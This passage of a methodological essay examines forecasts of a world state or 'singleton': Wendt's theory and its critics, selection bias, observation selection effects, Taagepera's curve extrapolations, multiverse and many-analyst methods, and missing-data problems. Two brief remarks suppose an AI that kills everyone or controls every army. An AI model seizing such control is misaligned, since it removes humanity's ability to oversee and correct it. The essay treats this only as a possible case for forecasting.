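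1. People and groups want recognition as well as physical security. To recognize others is to accept that they have rights and that one owes them reasons for violating those rights.
2. States live in anarchy, which means that no authority stands above them. They can therefore seek recognition by force.
3. States in anarchy must protect themselves, so they compete to build better weapons, and war becomes more destructive.
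4. Unequal recognition doesn't last. People who lack it eventually resist, and suppressing them is expensive. Wendt also follows the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel in arguing that a master gains little from the recognition of a slave whom he considers worthless.
5. When groups recognize each other as equals, they begin to share a larger identity.
6. Recognition is secure only when a higher authority can enforce it, so any arrangement without such an authority is unstable.
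7. A world state that recognized everyone equally would have nothing inside it that must eventually destroy it.

Wendt concludes that a world state is inevitable. He guesses it will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument doesn't depend on this date.

Wendt's argument needs its premises about recognition because he doesn't think dangerous weapons would be enough to make states unite. Nuclear-armed states can deter each other, so they may prefer a standoff to giving up their sovereignty. They may also distrust one another too much to create a common authority, even if it would make them all safer. In his view, they will unite only when their people come to see themselves as members of a larger group.

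He divides the process into five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it won't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, since each treats the others as enemies | Equal rivals exhaust themselves, and conquered peoples revolt |
| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited wars are still legitimate | Wars become costlier, and people don't want to die in them |
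| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | No state has to help another against an aggressor |
| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Members can leave, rearm and stop recognizing others |
| World state | An authority that can enforce everyone's recognition | It would last unless an outside shock destroyed it |

Wendt's stages are logical problems to solve, so the world could skip some or temporarily fall back. He thinks any step backward will eventually lead to "two steps forward."

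The last transition is the hardest to defend. Wendt admits that great powers have the least to gain from a world state, because they can already protect themselves and treat weaker states as they like. He expects this advantage to shrink as destructive weapons spread to smaller states and groups, citing North Korea and al-Qaeda. But great powers might instead work together to stop the spread, or accept the danger. A world state is inevitable only if every such alternative eventually fails.

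Wendt's treatment of nationalism is also open to objection. He counts twentieth-century decolonization in his favor, even though it greatly increased the number of states. He argues that the colonies were struggling for recognition, and that people have to be recognized before they can willingly join something larger. If both mergers and breakups support the theory, counting them can't test it. The theory does make the narrower prediction that unions whose members recognize each other as equals should survive more often than empires. Czechoslovakia might count against this, because it split peacefully in 1993 although it was a democracy and its two republics had equal legal status. Wendt could answer that many Slovaks did not *feel* recognized as equals, but then a researcher would need a way to measure recognition that doesn't depend on whether the union survived.

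### Does history need a purpose?

Wendt belongs to the constructivist school, which holds that world politics depends on people's shared ideas as well as on material power. In 1992 he wrote that "anarchy is what states make of it." Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that Wendt's theory of an inevitable world state abandons this idea. Shannon argued that if people create world politics through their ideas and choices, they can also change its direction. A world state is then possible, but hardly anything in social life is inevitable, and in his view Wendt's theory leaves too little room for human agency.

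Wendt's reply, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), appeared in the same issue of the journal. His original article had already defended the theory against this kind of objection. He argued there that people could affect how soon a world state came, by what route and with how much human suffering. States would lose the freedom to make war, but their people would be able to do things together that were impossible under anarchy. He also warned that belief in an inevitable end could lead people to use violence to speed it up.

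This shows that the theory is compatible with people making choices, but Shannon's objection also concerns where those choices can lead. Suppose that in every generation the great powers can freely choose to keep or surrender their independence. A world state is inevitable only if they can't keep choosing independence forever. Wendt therefore needs a cause that eventually makes independence untenable, and he offers destructive weapons and resentment.

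E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises a different objection to teleological theories, including Wendt's. History is path-dependent when early events, even accidental ones, limit what can happen later. For example, if two superpowers reach a stable nuclear standoff, they may build institutions and habits that make unification harder. Wendt allows for many paths but assumes they all lead to the same destination, whereas under path dependence some could end elsewhere.

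Wendt's argument can answer these objections without assuming that history has a purpose. A ball released inside a bowl rolls to the bottom because of gravity, friction and the shape of the bowl, and we can predict where it will stop without saying that it seeks the bottom. Wendt similarly attributes the outcome to constraints on the system, not to the end-state acting on the past.

He still thinks an explanation that ignores the end state is incomplete. He compares the international system to a growing organism and argues that we could not fully explain how a puppy develops without knowing what an adult dog is like. But we know what puppies become because people have watched many grow up, and no one has watched an international system of this kind reach maturity. The comparison therefore assumes what it is meant to support.

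The argument therefore needs only a mechanism, such as "States compete for better weapons, and this makes independence too dangerous." This causal claim could be false. Adding a purpose makes the argument harder to test, because someone who already assumes the outcome can dismiss every setback as temporary. Without the purpose, "inevitable" also becomes conditional. A world state will form if the pressures continue, all the alternatives fail and nothing destroys civilization first.

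### Choosing cases by how they ended

Wendt suggests three kinds of evidence for his theory: the long-run consolidation of political authority, the histories of existing states, and computer simulations. The second kind has a serious problem, because a study limited to existing states leaves out the attempts at unification that failed.

Selecting on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the result one wants to explain. In 1990, the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how this can mislead. Some scholars had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, noticed that their governments repressed labor unions, and concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes examined a much larger group of developing countries, she found little connection between repression and growth, and many governments had repressed unions without rapid growth.

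Suppose a researcher studies 20 successful unifications but leaves out 80 attempts that failed. If 18 of the uniting states faced an outside threat, it will seem that threats unite people, even if threats were just as common in the failed attempts.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside threat | 18 | 72 | 20% |
| No outside threat | 2 | 8 | 20% |

In these invented figures, threats are common everywhere and make no difference to the chance of success. The researcher couldn't have discovered this from the successes alone.

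A study of unification should include at least three kinds of cases that such samples omit. The first is failed conquests, such as Napoleon's attempt to dominate Europe. The second is unions that broke apart. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958, but Syria left in 1961, and the West Indies Federation lasted only from 1958 to 1962. The third is places where several states coexisted for centuries without any of them absorbing the rest. This third kind is easy to overlook because it involves no event that a history of unification would cover.

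Successful cases alone are still useful for some questions. One union that formed without an outside threat refutes the claim that unions always need such a threat. A detailed history can also show how a threat led people to unite. But researchers also need failed cases to estimate how often unification succeeds or how much a threat helps.

### Modern Europe and older systems of states

A sample can also make unification look too difficult. Much of the theory of international relations comes from modern Europe, where alliances defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars. A common lesson is that states balance, meaning they arm or ally to stop any one state from dominating. If this happens everywhere, a would-be world conqueror will always face a stronger coalition.

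In 2007, William Wohlforth and eight colleagues tested this idea outside modern Europe. They studied eight systems of states spanning more than two thousand years, including the Near East at the time of Assyria, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, ancient India, and China before Qin's victory. In each, they asked whether the other states balanced against the strongest and whether the balancing succeeded.

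They found that systems of states have no general tendency toward balance. Balancing often failed because each state hoped others would do it, or because states didn't recognize the main threat in time. Qin's rivals formed alliances against it, but Qin broke these up with separate deals and bribes. Some states also failed to copy the reforms that had made the strongest one powerful.

Domination also had limits. Many conquerors lacked the administration to govern what they took, or ruled people who remained loyal to their old communities. Systems could also expand until they included new powers strong enough to resist. These findings matter for a singleton because better administration would remove one of the limits, and once a system covers the whole Earth, no new power could enter it from elsewhere on the planet.

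Someone who studied only modern Europe would probably think a world conquest less likely than someone who studied all these systems, while someone who studied only successful unifications would think it more likely. Even the wider study doesn't give us a base rate, because Wohlforth and his colleagues did not choose their eight systems at random, historians can reasonably disagree about where one system ends and another begins, and no ancient state had to deal with nuclear weapons.

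### Why a divided world finds no singleton in its past

The absence of any past singleton may not show that singletons don't last, because what people can observe may depend on the conditions that put them in a position to observe it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

If singletons never end, historians in a world that is still divided will always find that it has never had one, because any singleton that had formed would still exist. They will find this whether singletons form on many other planets or only a few. So the fact that our world has never had a singleton is no evidence that a singleton would collapse.

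The absence of singletons from the historical record also doesn't prove that one would last. If singletons hardly ever formed but usually collapsed when they did, most divided worlds would still have no record of one.

It is more controversial whether the historical record is evidence of how *often* singletons form. Suppose that a divided world has a 10 percent chance of becoming a singleton in each century. After 50 centuries, about 5 of 1,000 such worlds would still be divided. With a 1 percent chance, about 605 would be. If we treat our own world as one that could have become a singleton, then finding it still divided favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly 120. But if we consider only observers in divided worlds, they would all find their world divided at either rate, so the record doesn't favor one rate over the other.

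A similar dispute concerns extinction. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people may underestimate the risk of certain catastrophes because no one would be alive to study them if they had happened. They called this effect an "anthropic shadow." Teruji Thomas argues that there is no such shadow, and that our survival should count as evidence in the usual way.

The case for using the evidence is stronger for singletons than for extinction. The citizens of a world republic could observe that they lived in a singleton, so we could have made a different observation. This argument fails if the singleton is a machine that killed everyone. Even when the evidence counts, the calculation above has the same weakness as Laplace's rule, because it assumes the chance never changes.

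Observation selection is less of a problem for regional empires. People lived outside Rome and after its fall, so they could record both its success and its collapse.

### A design for comparing cases

A researcher can reduce these biases by choosing cases with a rule that doesn't mention how they ended. For example, the researcher could take every group of three or more independent states that regularly fought or negotiated with one another, and examine each group at the start of every century from 1000 BCE to 1800 CE. The outcome would be whether one state controlled all the others 200 years later. This includes failed conquests and lasting divisions. To include secessions, the researcher would also follow each successful union to see whether it broke apart. Because the same group would appear many times, the analysis should not treat these observations as independent. The researcher should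 register the list of cases before analyzing them.

The rule can't recover cases that left no records. Large empires often kept archives and built monuments, while a short-lived league of towns may have left almost nothing. The researcher should report which regions and periods are missing and check whether the result changes when the study is limited to places with good records.

The researcher should then describe each case as it looked at the starting date, using sources written before the outcome where possible, because later writers knew which facts would turn out to matter. The main narrative of Qin's rise comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century after the unification. He also served the Han dynasty, which had replaced Qin and benefited when people thought badly of it. Some of the laws on bamboo strips found in a Qin official's tomb in 1975 were written before the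 unification, so they are less exposed to hindsight. But contemporary sources have their own biases, so a king's inscription, for example, is not reliable evidence of his popularity.

Researchers then code these descriptions as data, for instance by marking whether each case had an outside threat. The coders should not know the hypothesis or the outcome. Fischhoff's students couldn't disregard an outcome when he asked them to, so hiding it is safer than relying on coders to ignore it. An assistant could replace "Qin" with "State A" and remove dates and place names.

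Experts may recognize a famous case even when the names are hidden. Fischhoff avoided this by choosing events that his students were unlikely to know, but a study of unification can't leave out Qin and Rome. Coders can instead say at the end which cases they recognized, and the researcher can check whether they coded those differently. Hiding the names also won't help if the person who chose the passages knew the outcome and picked the ones that seemed to foreshadow it. A rule for choosing passages, or a second person who chooses them independently, would reduce this risk.

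At least two people should code every case separately so that the researcher can measure how often they agree. The percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two coders who both say "threat" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two coders agree on 84 of 100 cases, and each finds a threat in 80. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so they achieved half of the possible improvement over chance. A low kappa suggests that the definition of a threat is unclear. Coders with a high kappa apply the definition in the same way, but they may share the same mistake.

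Finally, for the cases that matter most, someone should write the strongest alternative history. Lebow (2009) argues that counterfactuals bring out assumptions that people take for granted. A good counterfactual starts at a particular date with a small change to something contemporaries thought could have gone either way, and follows the consequences step by step. According to Sima Qian, an assassin attacked the king of Qin in 227 BCE and nearly killed him. By then Qin had conquered one rival and taken the capital of another, so the king's death might only have delayed Qin's victory. A stronger alternative would start decades earlier, when Qin's rivals together were still a match for it, with a change that could have kept one of their alliances from falling apart.

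## Forecasting the date of a world state from the number and size of past states

Over thousands of years, the number of independent states has fallen and the largest ones have grown. Some researchers have fitted a curve to this record and extended it to the year when only one state would remain. The published dates range from about 2200 to 5300, and they differ mainly because researchers measured different things, studied different periods or chose different curves.

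### The effective number of states

One of the best-documented extrapolations comes from the political scientist Rein Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*. A polity is an independent political unit of any kind, from a village to an empire. Simply counting polities is a poor way to measure how divided the world is, because Monaco counts as much as China. Taagepera therefore used the effective number of polities:

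N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

A is the world's total land area, Aᵢ is the area of polity i, and Σ sums the squares over all polities. N is the number of equal-sized polities that would give the same concentration. Political scientists use the same formula to describe how many parties matter in a parliament.

Suppose that four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land. The squares of these shares add up to 2,025 + 841 + 441 + 25 = 3,332, so N is 10,000 / 3,332, or 3.0. If the smallest state split into five equal parts, the number of states would double to eight, but N would rise only to 3.02. If the two largest states merged, N would fall to 1.7.

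N depends mostly on the large states, so a researcher can often calculate it without knowing much about the small ones. In an example from Taagepera, two states hold 53 and 17 percent of a territory, and nobody knows who holds the rest. N is 2.82 if two equal states share the remainder and 3.23 if countless tiny ones do, so the missing information makes little difference. It matters much more for the distant past. Around 3000 BCE, the first Egyptian states controlled only about 0.1 percent of the world's land, so N depended on the number of villages and hunting bands elsewhere. Taagepera thinks N may have been as high as a million, with a possible lower limit of 100,000.

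### Two curves and two dates

Taagepera assumed that N falls by a constant percentage each year, which makes the curve exponential. He had no theoretical reason to expect the decline to speed up or slow down, and this is the simplest assumption. He fitted one curve to the areas of polities and another to their populations:

By area: N = 1300e^(−0.0019t), with r² = 0.90

By population: N = 31e^(−0.0008t), with r² = 0.68

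In these equations, t is the year CE (years BCE are negative), and e is a constant of about 2.718. The r² value measures how closely a curve fits, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect fit. To find when one polity would remain, we set N to 1 and take natural logarithms:

By area: t = ln(1300) / 0.0019 = 7.17 / 0.0019 ≈ 3774

By population: t = ln(31) / 0.0008 = 3.43 / 0.0008 ≈ 4292

Taagepera rounds these dates to 3800 and 4300, and gives the world a 50 percent chance of being a single polity at that time.

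Small changes in the rates shift the dates by centuries. With a rate of 0.0018 instead of 0.0019, the area date becomes 3983, about 200 years later. Rounding alone could put the population date anywhere between 4040 and 4580, because a published rate of 0.0008 could stand for anything between 0.00075 and 0.00085.

The two curves also contradict each other, because they reach N = 1 in different years, yet a state that ruled all the land would also rule all the people. Taagepera expected N by population to lie between 1 and N by area, since large states tend to form where many people live. With no other information, he estimated it as the geometric mean of those limits, which is the square root of N by area. The separate curves come close to this rule, but they cross at about N = 2 instead of 1. When he adjusted both slightly to fit the rule exactly, they reached 1 in the year 3982.

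The actual values scatter widely around the area curve, though all lie within a factor of ten of it. The lower edge of that band reaches 1 around the year 2600, so Taagepera considers a world state highly unlikely in the next six centuries. The upper edge doesn't reach 1 until almost the year 5000.

A good fit to five thousand years can also hide a trend that stopped long ago. Measured by population, N had fallen to about 5 by the year 100, when Han China and Rome ruled much of humanity. Since then it has risen and fallen without a lasting decline. In 1995 it was 15, while the fitted curve gives about 6. A record starting in the year 100 would show no downward trend to extend.

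### Why the published dates differ by three thousand years

Taagepera compared his results with three earlier forecasts. In 1967, the anthropologist Raoul Naroll estimated a 50 percent chance of a world state by 2200. Robert Carneiro, another anthropologist, projected in 1978 that the number of political units would fall to one around 2300. In 1973, Louis Marano extrapolated the growth of the largest empire and projected that it would cover all of the Earth's land in 3500.

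In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), Taagepera used the combined area of the three largest empires and projected that they would hold only 75 percent of the land by the year 3000. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (2004), Peregrine, Ember and Ember concluded that a world state would probably appear by the year 5000. Their subtitle calls the study an exercise in "archaeomancy," or divination by archaeology.

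Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) made four projections in *More People, Fewer States*. The chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* uses the effective number of states, and *How Top States Have Become Larger* uses the largest state's share of the world's land and people.

| Forecast | Measure | Curve or assumption | Date of a world state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Size of empires | A state as large as the Soviet Union will always exist | 50% chance by 2200 |
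| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | Exponential | 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Number of political units | Decline continues to one | About 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1978 | Area of the three largest empires | Logistic (S-shaped) | Well after 3000 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | N by area | Exponential | 3800 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | N by population | Exponential | 4300 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Level of political integration | Quadratic | By 5000 |
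| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | N by area | Exponential | 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | N by population | Exponential | 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of land | Exponential | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Largest state's share of people | Exponential | 5300 |

The last four rows have the same authors and the same kind of curve, so the 1,600-year gap between them comes mainly from the measure. Measuring by land gives earlier dates than measuring by population because empires gained territory faster than they increased their share of the world's population. China, for example, had 37 percent of the world's population in 1800 but only 21 percent in 1995. Wealth would be another reasonable measure, but nobody has reliable figures for the wealth of ancient empires. In 1975, N was 21 by area, 14 by population and 10 by gross national product.

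Taagepera and Nemčok combine their four estimates into a date of 4600, which is also their simple average. All four assume that the long trend continues, and averaging them can't correct an error in that assumption. The book's reference list includes none of the works by Naroll, Marano, Carneiro, or Peregrine and colleagues, so readers who rely on it won't learn how much earlier some of the other dates are.

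Counting political units instead of weighting them by size introduces another uncertainty. In his 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro estimated that there were about half a million independent political units around 1500 BCE and 193 at the time of the lecture. If the number kept falling at the same average percentage rate, one state would remain in about 4350. His 1978 estimate, a peak of 600,000 units around 1000 BCE, would move that date to about 3970. To fall from 193 to one by 2300, the number of states would have to shrink about eight times as fast as it did on average after 1500 BCE. Carneiro still called the trend irresistible in 2005, but by then he thought a world state would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands."

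The choice of curve matters just as much. In his 1978 article, Taagepera noted that an exponential curve fitted to the peak sizes of the largest empires between 3000 BCE and 100 CE would exceed the Earth's total land area by 2200. He therefore chose a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches a ceiling but never reaches it. Strictly speaking, such a curve gives no date for a world state.

He also showed that the same data could be interpreted as a series of jumps. Before about 700 BCE no empire held more than 1.4 million square kilometers. A messenger on horseback could cover at most 100 kilometers a day, so the borders of an empire of roughly that size were about a week's ride from its center. Rulers could not closely supervise governors farther away, who tended to become independent princes. The Medes and Persians then built an empire of more than 5 million square kilometers, probably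 because they had learned to delegate power without losing it and used relay stations to send messages faster. Another jump began around 1600 with European technology. If empires grow mainly after such inventions, the date of a world state depends on the next invention, which a smooth curve cannot forecast.

Peregrine and colleagues used a longer period than the others. They coded the political integration of 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years and fitted a quadratic curve, which allows the rate of change to vary. They acknowledged potential problems with this method. Their forecast of a world state *by* 5000 is compatible with one in 3800, so it differs less from Taagepera's dates than it first appears.

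All these forecasts use time as a stand-in for whatever makes states grow. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, considers population density instead. He suggests that nations gave up some autonomy when they joined the League of Nations and the United Nations, and he finds a strong relationship between this "voluntary federation" and density in the twentieth century. The analysis gives no date for a world state. If density is the cause, unification could stall when population stops growing, which the United Nations expects in the 2080s. However, Graber's regression has only 11 observations, one for each decade, and two things that both changed steadily over a century will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Members of the United Nations also keep their own armies, so joining it is a small step toward a world state.

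### Empires that were supposed to last

Naroll's early date depended partly on his assumption that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union was in 1967. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to shrink or break up. It covered about 22 million square kilometers, but after it broke up in 1991, the largest remaining state was Russia, with about 17 million. Taagepera remarks that people could have made the same assumption about the British Empire seventy years before Naroll.

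Naroll had studied the rise and fall of many empires but still treated the size of the largest one of his own time as a minimum for the future. Taagepera's 1978 article was more cautious. He wrote that the long trend made a further breakup of the Soviet Union, Canada or China somewhat more likely than the creation of new, larger states, but that their growth curves suggested all three would remain stable.

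The world became less concentrated during most of the twentieth century. By area, N fell to a record low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. It had risen to 19 by 1990 and reached 24 after the Soviet Union broke up. A forecaster in 1925 who assumed that N would fall by 0.19 percent a year from its value at the time would have expected a world state in about 3080. A forecaster who made the same assumption in 1995 would have expected one in about 3670, almost 600 years later.

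Taagepera would not forecast this way. He compares an individual empire to one day's weather within a climate, and he uses the curve for the whole period because it smooths out such fluctuations. This is reasonable if the long-term trend continues, but a few decades of data can't show whether a reversal is temporary.

The figure of 9 also depends on what counts as an independent state. Taagepera includes Canada and Australia in the British Empire until 1945, when they joined the United Nations, although both had been members of the League of Nations since 1920 and largely governed themselves. If Canada and Australia count separately, a rough calculation with his areas for the largest states gives an N of about 14 in 1925, and much of the rise in N since then disappears.

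Many record-breaking empires became so large by claiming thinly populated land, such as the Mongols' steppe or Britain's Australian desert and Canadian tundra. This kind of growth can't continue, because states have now divided up all such land except Antarctica. As Taagepera points out, a state can break the record for area only by taking territory from other states or merging with them. This is a reason to expect the area trend to slow, although he does not conclude that concentration has ended.

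He also sees limits to fragmentation, since N would have stayed below 30 even if Russia had lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec had left Canada, China had lost Tibet, and India had lost Kashmir and the Sikh region. *Global State Formation*, a paper from a project on the growth of cities and states since the Bronze Age, argues that decolonization has only masked the long trend toward fewer and larger polities. Its evidence includes the growing size of the leading powers, from the Dutch to the British to the United States. This may be true, but the argument, like Wendt's treatment of decolonization, needs a rule for telling whether a trend has been temporarily masked or has reversed.

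A continuing trend toward larger states would not imply that states are becoming more durable. Taagepera measured how long 78 large polities kept more than half of their peak area. The median was 130 years, and it had not changed in five millennia. He included only polities that had already fallen below that threshold, so the median might be higher if the calculation allowed for survivors such as Russia and China.

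### Choices made after seeing the results

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices of data, measure and method that an analyst can make after seeing the results. The psychologists Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced the term in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with no real effect, in which a standard statistical test should falsely find an effect 5 percent of the time. Their simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants, adjust for participants' sex or drop an experimental condition. With all these freedoms, the researcher could find an effect about 61 percent of the time.

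An honest researcher can make the same mistake. Someone who gets a date of 3800 from land data and no date from population data since the year 100 may sincerely decide that land is the better measure, but might have preferred population if the results had been reversed.

Taagepera took several precautions against this. He took the areas of most states from historical atlases, which he said limited his ability to adjust the data to suit his model. When he relied on written sources, he checked them against the atlases. He used a high estimate of N before the first states, because a lower one would have made his two curves agree better and tested his model less severely. He warned that "extrapolation is not prediction," and he published the weaker result for population as well as the stronger one for area.

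Even with the atlases, he had to choose the curve, the starting date and how to treat regions that had no contact with one another. He treated the whole world as one system even when the Americas were isolated from Eurasia, and argued that a good fit would justify this. But a wrong assumption can also produce a good fit, so to test the assumption he would have had to compare the result with one for Eurasia and Africa alone.

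In a multiverse analysis, researchers repeat an analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). To forecast the date of a world state, an analyst might use the effective number of states, the largest state's share or the three largest states' combined share, each by area or by population. The simple number of states is a seventh measure. If there are also three starting dates, three curves and two ways of counting self-governing colonies, the analyst has 7 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 126 models.

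The analyst can then see which choices matter. If switching from land to population changes the date by a thousand years, but switching between two treatments of colonies changes it by only fifty, critics should concentrate on the first choice. The analyst still can't see the effects of choices they never thought of, which is a reason to involve other people.

### One question and 73 teams

In a many-analyst study, several teams answer the same question with the same data. Nate Breznau and colleagues published a large one in 2022, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*. They had 161 researchers in 73 teams test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams received the same international survey data and produced 1,253 statistical models.

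About 58 percent of the estimates were not statistically different from zero. Another 25 percent indicated that immigration reduced support, and 17 percent indicated that it increased support. In their overall conclusions, the teams rejected the hypothesis roughly three-fifths of the time, supported it about a quarter of the time, and otherwise said that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded more than a hundred decisions the teams made, such as which countries to include, but these decisions explained less than 5 percent of the variation in the estimates.

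In one respect, the teams disagreed less than these percentages suggest. Maya Mathur and colleagues replied in 2023 that nearly all the estimated effects were very small, so the teams disagreed more about whether an effect was statistically significant than about whether it was large. Forecasts that put a world state in 2300 and in 5300, however, differ by 3,000 years.

It is also unclear how much the researchers' own views mattered. The original study found that their prior beliefs explained little of the variation. But George Borjas and Breznau reanalyzed the experiment in 2024 and found that teams who favored immigration tended to report more favorable effects than teams who opposed it. They traced the difference to the models the teams chose. The teams' opinions were not randomly assigned, so something else about the teams might explain those choices. Still, the result suggests how hoping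 for a world state, or fearing one, could influence a forecast through decisions that each look technical.

A many-analyst study could give every team the same data on the areas and populations of past states and ask for the probability of a world state by 2500 and by 4000. The results would show how much disagreement remains when the evidence is the same, which the existing forecasts can't show because they used different data. Every team would also need the same definition of a world state.

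### Moralizing gods and missing records

Researchers also have to decide how to treat gaps in the historical record, and a dispute about religion shows how much this can matter. Some scholars think that belief in moralizing gods, who punish people for wronging one another, helped large societies form by making strangers more trustworthy. Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues tested this idea in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (2019). They used Seshat, a databank of coded information about past societies, to examine 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. They concluded that moralizing gods usually appeared only after a society had become complex, typically once it had about a million people. If so, belief in these gods could not have caused the earlier growth.

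Bret Beheim and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021). They found that 61 percent of the data points on moralizing gods were missing, mostly for societies with fewer than a million people. The original analysis had counted the missing data as cases where people did not believe in such gods.

This invented example shows why that matters.

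| Century | Population | Surviving evidence about belief | Coding if "unknown" becomes "absent" |
|---|---:|---|---|
| First | 50,000 | None, because nobody could write | Absent |
| Second | 300,000 | None, because nobody could write | Absent |
| Third | 1,200,000 | A text about a god who punishes thieves | Present |

In the last column, the god appears after the population passes a million. But people might have believed in the god for centuries before anyone could write about it. We can infer from the text only that the belief began by the third century, so the apparent effect of population may be an effect of writing.

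When Beheim and colleagues used only the known cases, or estimated the missing ones with standard statistical methods, moralizing gods came before the increases in complexity rather than after them. This doesn't settle the question either, because small societies whose beliefs we know may differ from those that left no evidence, and those methods can't fully correct for a difference that nobody has observed.

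Whitehouse and colleagues retracted their paper in 2021 but continued to defend its main conclusion. They and their collaborators then collected more detailed data on beliefs about supernatural punishment. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (2022), Peter Turchin and colleagues again concluded that such beliefs had not driven the growth of complex societies. They argued that warfare and the resources to support it had contributed to both the beliefs and the growth. The retracted paper's conclusion may therefore be correct, but its 2019 analysis could not establish it.

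Forecasts of a world state face a similar problem, because historical atlases leave large areas blank. Taagepera assumes that people in these areas lived in small polities, some perhaps no larger than a family, but he calls this assumption debatable. The areas might have contained leagues or chiefdoms that left no records. If so, the world was less divided than he assumes, and N has fallen more slowly.

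Taagepera's range for N before the first states, around 3200 BCE, runs from 100,000 to a million. If N was a million, a constant rate of decline to 24 in 1995 leads to a world state in about 3550. If N was 100,000, the date is about 3980. These calculations are simpler than Taagepera's curve, which uses all the data, but they show that uncertainty about prehistoric villages can move a forecast by more than four centuries.

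A researcher should report both of these limits instead of a single guess at the unknown figure. For yes-or-no data, such as whether a society had a moralizing god, the researcher can run the analysis twice, first treating every unknown case as absent and then as present. If both analyses lead to the same conclusion, the missing data can't overturn it. If they don't, the researcher needs a reason to prefer one treatment, such as evidence about why the records are missing. Some statistical models can also use the periods with evidence to estimate how societies change, so the researcher doesn't have to fill every gap or discard every incomplete history.

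### Reporting a range without making every model equal

If 63 of the 126 models give a date before 4000, it does not follow that the probability of a world state by 4000 is 50 percent, because the number of models depends on how the analyst divided up the choices. Adding ten slightly different measures of area would make early dates more common without providing new evidence about the future.

The analyst should first exclude combinations that make no sense, such as an exponential curve that gives one state more than 100 percent of the land, and explain why. It is best to decide on these exclusions before seeing the dates. The report can then show the dates from all the remaining models and how much each choice changes them. It should also include models that give no date because they find no trend, since leaving them out would make a world state look inevitable.

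Analysts can test the models on earlier periods. Measured by population, N fell from about 1,000 in 3000 BCE to about 5 in the year 100. A forecaster in the year 100 who extended that decline at a constant rate would have expected a world state around 1040. Nearly a thousand years after that date, N was 15. This is one failure, from an unusually low starting point, but it is a good reason to give less weight to models that extend a population trend from its lowest value. An analyst can repeat the test from many starting dates and compare each model with a forecast that N will not change.

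The analyst can then give the models different weights and combine them:

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

Each P on the right is the probability of a world state if one view of the future is correct. Each weight w is the probability that that view is correct, so the weights add up to 1. In the following invented example, an analyst estimates the chance of a world state by 3800.

| View of the future | Chance of a world state by 3800 | Analyst's weight | Contribution |
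|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The trend by area continues | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| The trend by population continues | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Neither trend continues | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| Total | | 100% | 19% |

Equal weights would give 28 percent. Weights of 50 percent for the area trend, 20 percent for the population trend and 30 percent for the last view would give about 33 percent. The weights are judgments, but an analyst who publishes them, with the reasons for each, lets readers replace the ones they disagree with. The analyst can also report the result for several sets of weights, so that readers don't mistake 19 percent for a measurement.

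The last row of such a calculation has to allow for causes of a world state that have no counterpart in the five thousand years covered by historical atlases, such as nuclear weapons or advanced AI. The result also leaves out singletons that are not states. For example, an AI that controlled every army could leave today's borders, and therefore N by area, unchanged.

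## Formal models whose assumptions decide the result

Unlike extrapolating a curve, building a formal model requires assumptions about how a singleton would form or end. The modeler then derives a forecast from these assumptions. The forecast can be badly wrong even if the derivation is valid, because validity only guarantees that the conclusion is true if the assumptions are. For example, if a modeler believes that a world government could never fall and writes this into the equations, the numerical forecast will reflect that belief, perhaps with great apparent precision, and a reader who checks the algebra will find no mistake.

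Pfleiderer (2020), in *Chameleons*, uses that name for models in finance and economics whose assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world, but whose conclusions people apply to it without enough criticism. Such a model can begin innocently, with terms that seem to relate somehow to the real world and assumptions that aren't unrealistic enough for readers to dismiss at once, as Pfleiderer describes in a passage quoted by Foss (2014) in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*. Foss also quotes Pfleiderer's phrase "theoretical cherry picking," which means choosing assumptions because they lead to the result one wants.

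### A two-state model

Suppose that the world is always either divided or under a singleton. Mathematicians call these conditions "states," which here does not mean countries. Each year, a divided world has a probability *p* of forming a singleton, and an existing singleton has a probability *q* of dissolving. Neither probability ever changes.

If *q* is 0, the singleton is an absorbing state, a condition that the world can enter but never leave. The chance that a singleton forms within *n* years is

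P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

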